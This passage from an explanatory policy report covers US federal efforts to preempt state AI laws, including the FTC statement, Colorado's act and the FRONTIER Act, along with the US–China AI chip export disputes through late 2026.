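In its framework of March 20, 2026, the administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." According to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), this meant broad preemption of existing state AI laws combined with "light-touch" regulation by existing agencies. Kratsios described preemption as a give-and-take that had to include exceptions for matters such as child safety and states' own purchases of AI.

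This was a retreat from "supersedes everybody," but it did not go far enough for some Republicans. Morgan Lewis' *Prepping for White House's Proposed AI Framework* noted that Senator Hawley had signaled resistance to broadly overriding state safeguards, and advised companies that existing state laws remained in effect in the meantime. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems."

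On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement about AI accuracy. Executive Order 14365 had called for such a statement. The theory is that a state law requires deception, which federal law forbids, if it forces a developer to change a model's truthful answers, for instance to even out results between groups. According to Broadband Breakfast, the proposed statement treats laws such as Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflict with federal regulation.

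Federal law does override state law that conflicts with it, but a conflict is difficult to show here. A law requiring a company to check its hiring software for discrimination does not obviously require it to lie to anyone. A policy statement is also only the agency's reading of the law, and judges may disagree with it. EPIC told the commission that it had no authority to preempt state law at all.

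### Colorado

Colorado's AI Act was the administration's favorite example of a bad state law, and Trump's order had criticized it. The legislature passed the act in 2024, and Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it with misgivings and asked for changes. It covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, and required the developers of these systems and the businesses using them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In August 2025 the state postponed the act's effective date to June 2026.

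Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the law. No court had ruled on the suits when Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026. The new law relies mainly on giving people notice, and EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements." The FTC proposed its statement seven weeks after the signing.

The administration could reasonably count this as a success, but it probably doesn't deserve all the credit, because Colorado had been trying to rewrite the law since before Trump's speech and his later order. The state also kept regulating. On August 11 its attorney general proposed rules to "clarify and implement" the Colorado AI Act, according to the law firm Proskauer, which warned businesses using AI tools not to assume the law was irrelevant to them.

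### The Obernolte–Trahan bills

Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, released before the March framework, was the first legislative text for a federal standard. Besides copyright, it covered consumer safety, child protection and the liability of online platforms. MultiState judged that it faced significant political hurdles. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a bipartisan alternative, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have turned the main state requirements for companies building the most powerful models into federal ones. Those companies would have had to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents, submit to outside audits and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. State attorneys general could help enforce these duties.

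In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate what happens once a model is in use. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) names two California laws that the draft would override. AB 2013 makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and the draft would have limited such reporting to the largest developers. SB 942 requires large AI services to mark generated images, audio and video, and the draft offered only voluntary standards in place of part of that requirement.

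The draft's line between development and use, like the one in the worked example above, would give a model's developer one set of rules and leave New York City's hiring law alone. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. On June 16, more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counted 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among them, so the states' resistance was bipartisan. The legislators warned that the three-year freeze would keep them from responding while AI advanced quickly.

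The sponsors spent seven weeks narrowing the draft into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The House received the bill on July 23, 2026, a year after the summit, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two committees that day.

The bill's duties rise with a company's size. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and more than $10 billion in spending would have to hire a licensed outside body to judge continuously whether they were keeping catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that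 posed an imminent catastrophic risk for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 on a full one. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes these provisions and says the preemption clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced," in an announcement carried by Capitol Releases. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was less enthusiastic. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

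On November 19, after the elections, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow. It calls for "floor preemption," under which a state law stays in force if it protects people more than the federal law does.

| Version | What states would lose | What states would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically on developing AI models, for three years | Laws on deploying and using AI; general laws such as civil rights, privacy and product liability |
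| H.R. 9925, July 2026 | New duties for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | General laws; rules for businesses and people who use AI; protections for minors; rules for the state's own AI |
| Trahan's summary, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the bill | Laws more protective than the bill |

A federal standard that set only a floor would not achieve what Trump wanted. If New York set a shorter deadline than Congress did, developers would keep working to New York's, and the most restrictive state would still rule. A floor would also start new arguments about which law is stricter. If a state demanded faster incident reports but weaker audits, somebody would have to decide whether its law was more protective.

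### State laws and the elections

States kept legislating on AI. California passed SB 53 two months after the speech, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's executive order. Shortly before the June draft came out, the Illinois legislature passed a safety bill for the most powerful models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Six months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI, they were "increasingly doing just that," according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026).

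The California and New York laws have broadly similar requirements, which weakens the claim that developers face fifty conflicting sets of state rules, at least for the biggest developers. These laws also made a federal bill easier to write, because Obernolte and Trahan could take their main requirements from laws that states had already passed. That would have been impossible if the moratorium had stopped the states in July 2025.

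In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and they take control in January. Axios had predicted in June that if Democrats retook the House, the party's own AI framework would probably replace Trahan's deal with Obernolte as the basis for legislation. Trahan's move to a floor looks like an attempt to keep the bill alive in a Democratic House. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) expects that the elections won't end the patchwork but could bring a federal standard. Trump would still have to sign such a standard, unless two-thirds of each house overrode a veto. H.R. 9925 lapses with the current Congress.

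As of December 2026, no federal statute displaces state AI laws in general. The executive order binds federal agencies, the March framework is a request, and the FTC's statement is a proposal. A court can still strike down a state law that conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, but neither the task force nor the FTC's theory has yet led to such a ruling. A company that sells a model nationwide must still obey the law of every state where it does business, as it had to when Trump spoke.

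## China: the race, exports and chips

In the speech, Trump treated China as both a rival and a partner. He said America had started the AI race and would win it because "we will not allow any foreign nation to beat us," and he promised that American children would not live under the algorithms of adversaries. Moments later, according to Rev's transcript, he said that "we're getting along very well with China" and that he had a lot of respect for President Xi Jinping. Earlier in the speech, he had said that a trade deal with China was nearly complete.

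Advanced AI chips made it difficult for Trump to compete with China and trade with it at the same time. They were one of America's clearest advantages in the race and one of the things China most wanted from the talks.

### The size of the American lead

Trump said the United States was leading China "very, very substantially." Six weeks earlier, Sacks had called the race very close and said Chinese models were perhaps three to six months behind.

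The measurements available at the time support Sacks's view. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 used data from a website where people compare two chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote each. On that site, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, later calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

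Trump's description fits computing power much better. In Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power and China about 15 percent, although the survey covered only a fraction of the world's machines.

In late 2026 the strongest public models are still American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. The leading American companies also have stronger models they have not released, so comparing public models probably understates the gap. A lag of the same number of months also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, a country seven months behind has models that can handle tasks half as long. If it doubles every three and a half months, that country's models can handle tasks only a quarter as long.

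### Eleven times the power

Trump said that in Biden's last year China had added "11 times as much power generation capacity" as the United States, which is about right. China's energy regulator reported roughly 429 gigawatts of new capacity for 2024. The US Energy Information Administration counted 48.6 gigawatts of large new projects, which makes the ratio about 9 to 1. But 10.3 of those gigawatts were batteries, which store electricity rather than generate it. Without them, the ratio is 11.2 to 1.

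But capacity is what a plant can produce at full output, and more than four-fifths of the capacity China added was wind and solar, which reach full output only some of the time. The research group Ember found that China's electricity demand grew by about 620 terawatt-hours in 2024 and America's by about 130, a ratio of less than 5 to 1. Trump made the comparison just after praising coal, but coal, gas and other thermal plants made up only about an eighth of the new capacity.

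He also promised that America would soon be "adding at least as much electric capacity as China." In 2025 China's capacity grew by about 540 gigawatts, while American developers added about 53.

### The theory of exports and the diffusion rule

The second of Trump's three pillars was to get "the entire world running on the backbone of American technology." He argued that Biden's export restrictions had alienated partners and driven "even our friends into the arms of China." He said the greatest threat was to forfeit the race and push those partners to use a rival's systems.

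This reasoning is reasonable because a country that fills its data centers with Nvidia chips also trains its engineers on Nvidia's software, so it will probably buy Nvidia again. The same would be true of a country that started with Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. But a country can switch to Chinese chips only if China has chips to sell. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would stay in China. The danger Trump described was therefore mostly a future one.

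His main example was the "Biden Diffusion rule." The Commerce Department published it in January 2025, days before Biden left office, to control where companies could build large AI data centers. It sorted countries into three groups. The chip counts below are in equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's leading data center chip in 2023.

| Group | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close partners | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
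| Most other countries | Poland, Israel, India, Brazil, the Gulf states | About 50,000 per country through 2027, with more for approved companies and for governments that signed security agreements |
| Countries under US arms embargoes, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | Effectively none |

Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year did not count toward a country's limit. The rule also required licenses to export the most powerful closed models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

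Trump had fair grounds to criticize the rule, because Biden's officials had put Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, in a lower group than Germany and Spain. But he was wrong to say he had repealed it "upon taking office." The department announced on May 13, 2025, that it was rescinding the rule, almost four months after the inauguration and two days before companies had to start complying. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which Kessler ran, did not formally remove the rule until November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau added there that the rule "has never been enforced."

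Nobody enforced the rule, so it could not have "crippled" American exports as Trump claimed it did, though it may have made some buyers hesitate. He would have had a stronger case against an earlier Biden rule, from October 2023, which had already required licenses for advanced chips going to the Gulf.

### The export order, step by step

Trump's replacement was the export order he signed at the summit. Under the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), American companies form groups, or consortia, and each offers foreign buyers a "full-stack" package. A package must have five layers:

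- chips, servers, data center storage, cloud services and networking
- systems for collecting and labeling data
- AI models
- security for the models and systems
- applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

The consortium must also name the countries it wants to sell to, list the federal help it wants, and explain who would build, own and run the data centers. It remains subject to export controls.

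The commerce secretary chooses among the proposals after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the White House science office. A group of agencies chaired by the secretary of state then coordinates the financial support, which can include loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, insurance against political risk, and feasibility studies. The order created no new fund, so the support has to come from programs Congress had already authorized.

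The Commerce Department launched the program on October 21, 2025, the order's 90-day deadline, as Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* notes. The first round of applications closed on June 30, 2026, with 78 proposals. That was three times what officials had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), which also reported that officials worried the Commerce and State Departments had too few staff to do the work.

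On November 16, 2026, the department named the first 33 consortia. According to Alina Maria Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026), American commercial diplomats will offer the 33 packages abroad from a "menu," and the consortia will also get faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Since November 30, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal, without offering all five layers. That change removes much of what was distinctive about the order, but it probably suits buyers, who may want chips from one supplier and software from another.

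In the speech, Trump also complained about the word "artificial." His Executive Order 14434 has since replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use, so the export program Commerce runs is now called the American SI Exports Program.

Being listed in the AI Exports Program does not guarantee a sale, and some of the sales would have happened anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil made this criticism in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), urging the administration to use the program as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue without it. The biggest chip exports have come through agreements between governments. In late November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced one with Qatar that allows the export of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with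 Qatar*, 2026).

### The plan's controls and the H20

Trump gave security controls half a sentence in the speech, promising to keep "necessary protections." The plan released that morning went much further, recommending that the government explore ways to verify where chips are, close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment, and press allies to adopt matching controls, possibly by using tariffs. It described denying adversaries advanced computing power as "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security."

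But on July 14, nine days before the summit, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to license sales of its H20 chip to China, reversing a block they had imposed in April. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within Biden's export limits. It does only about 15 percent as many calculations per second as an H100, but it has more memory and faster memory, so it is weak for training models but good for running them. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the decision was part of a trade deal with China over rare earth magnets.

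He also argued for selling chips to China, telling CNBC that America should sell it "enough that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack." If Chinese programmers keep writing for Nvidia's chips, Huawei has fewer customers and less money to improve its own. Nvidia also earns revenue it can spend on research. In this view, a complete ban gives Huawei the kind of captive market at home that Trump feared it would win abroad.

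Opponents answered that computing power was what Chinese developers lacked most. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. The electricity figures strengthen this objection, because China is adding so much generating capacity that it can power as many chips as it can get. In a July 28 letter to Lutnick, twenty national security specialists called the H20 decision a strategic misstep. They included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term.

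The opponents had the better argument. A chip adds to China's computing power as soon as somebody installs it, but American sales keep China dependent only if they stop Chinese companies from switching to Huawei. The Chinese government wanted those companies to switch whether or not the sales continued, and a company can buy Nvidia chips for this year's models while helping Huawei prepare for later models.

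### China's answer in Shanghai

On July 26, three days after the speech, Premier Li Qiang opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Without naming the United States, he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and listed the chip shortage among the obstacles to AI development. Li proposed a world AI cooperation organization, which China hoped to base in Shanghai. His government also published a 13-point action plan for global AI governance, which called for a leading role for the United Nations, shared safety standards, open-source development, and help for poorer countries to build data centers and train people.

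Trump had described AI as a race that one country would win, while Li described it as a technology that countries should govern together. But each government wanted other countries to build on its own companies' products. China had few chips to export, but its companies were releasing capable models that anyone could download for free. This is a problem for Trump's metaphor of a single "backbone," because a government can buy American chips through the export program and run a Chinese model on them, which makes it hard to say whose technology that government depends on.

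### From the H20 to the H200

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. Critics pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. On July 31 Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in its H20 chip, which the company denied, and Chinese officials later discouraged firms from buying it. Nvidia had hoped for H20 sales of $2 billion to $5 billion in the quarter that ended in October, but sold about $50 million.

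This counted against Lutnick's theory, because the customers he wanted to addict were turning the chip down. Trump responded on December 8, 2025, by announcing that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers a better chip, the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20 at the calculations used in training. The government would take a 25 percent share. In January 2026 Commerce set the conditions, which included testing in the United States, checks on the buyers, and a cap on total exports to China at half of what Nvidia sold to American customers. Because the chips would pass through the United States, the administration could collect its share as an import tariff. Chinese officials at first kept the H200 out too, then approved some purchases.

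On November 19, 2026, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records, revealing the scale of the American approvals. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security approved 879,868 of them between December 2025 and May 2026. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported that Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000.

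For comparison, Biden's diffusion rule would have allowed Poland about 50,000 H100 equivalents through 2027. The number of chips approved for China is more than seventeen times as large, though some of them may be weaker than an H100.

Four of the approved buyers, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although Inquisitr noted that some buyers were added to it only after getting their licenses. Chris McGuire, an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the approvals raised doubts about whether Commerce had properly reviewed the security risks, according to Raw Story's *'Simply no way'* (2026).

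EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped," and nobody has published a count of the chips that arrived. The records are therefore strong evidence of what the administration was willing to sell, but they give little indication of how much computing power China gained.

### New controls in both countries

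Senate Democrats used Trump and Xi's September 2026 meeting to press Trump on AI chips, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Over the next three months, the U.S. and Chinese governments both moved toward tighter controls.

China acted first. On October 16 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers companies that install restricted models abroad, but not foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. China could therefore keep winning foreign users with free models while holding back whatever its government considers sensitive. Until the ministry issues a final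 list, exporters must register their sales of these technologies in advance. The draft is in some tension with Li's warning in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game".

The American rule of November 19 addressed a gap in the older controls. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could still rent one in a data center abroad, such as in Malaysia, and train its model over the internet. Exporters now need a license if they know a data center anywhere in the world will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an arms embargo. Data centers that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

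Under the same rule, exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because officials think buyers there are more likely to pass them on. American-owned companies are exempt if they report what they do. All five countries were in the middle group of Biden's diffusion rule, so the administration brought back restrictions on some of the same countries in the document that formally ended that rule. The new restrictions are narrower and set no fixed limits on the number of chips. They respond to the danger that chips sold to a friendly country can end up serving China, which Trump did not mention when he attacked the diffusion rule.

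The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all remote access to overseas chips. If accurate, the report supports opponents of the H20 decision, because it suggests that Chinese laboratories can't easily replace American chips with domestic ones.

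Enforcement has been weak throughout. In a letter, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused Lutnick of failing to enforce his department's own controls (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Tells Lutnick*, 2026). Johnson reported that Nvidia had made $12 billion in deals with a company called Megaspeed and that some of the chips involved may have gone to China (*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Nash reported that federal investigators were examining whether anyone had unlawfully rerouted chips (*Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, 2026).

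Congress, meanwhile, was preparing to take some of these decisions away from the president. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three measures on exports to China to the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are, an idea also in the plan. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands to limit sales of chipmaking equipment. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

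On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval lawmakers needed to attach them to the defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of December 5, Congress had not passed the bill, which Trump would also have to sign. Even if it became law, the Commerce Department could keep approving H200 sales to China case by case.
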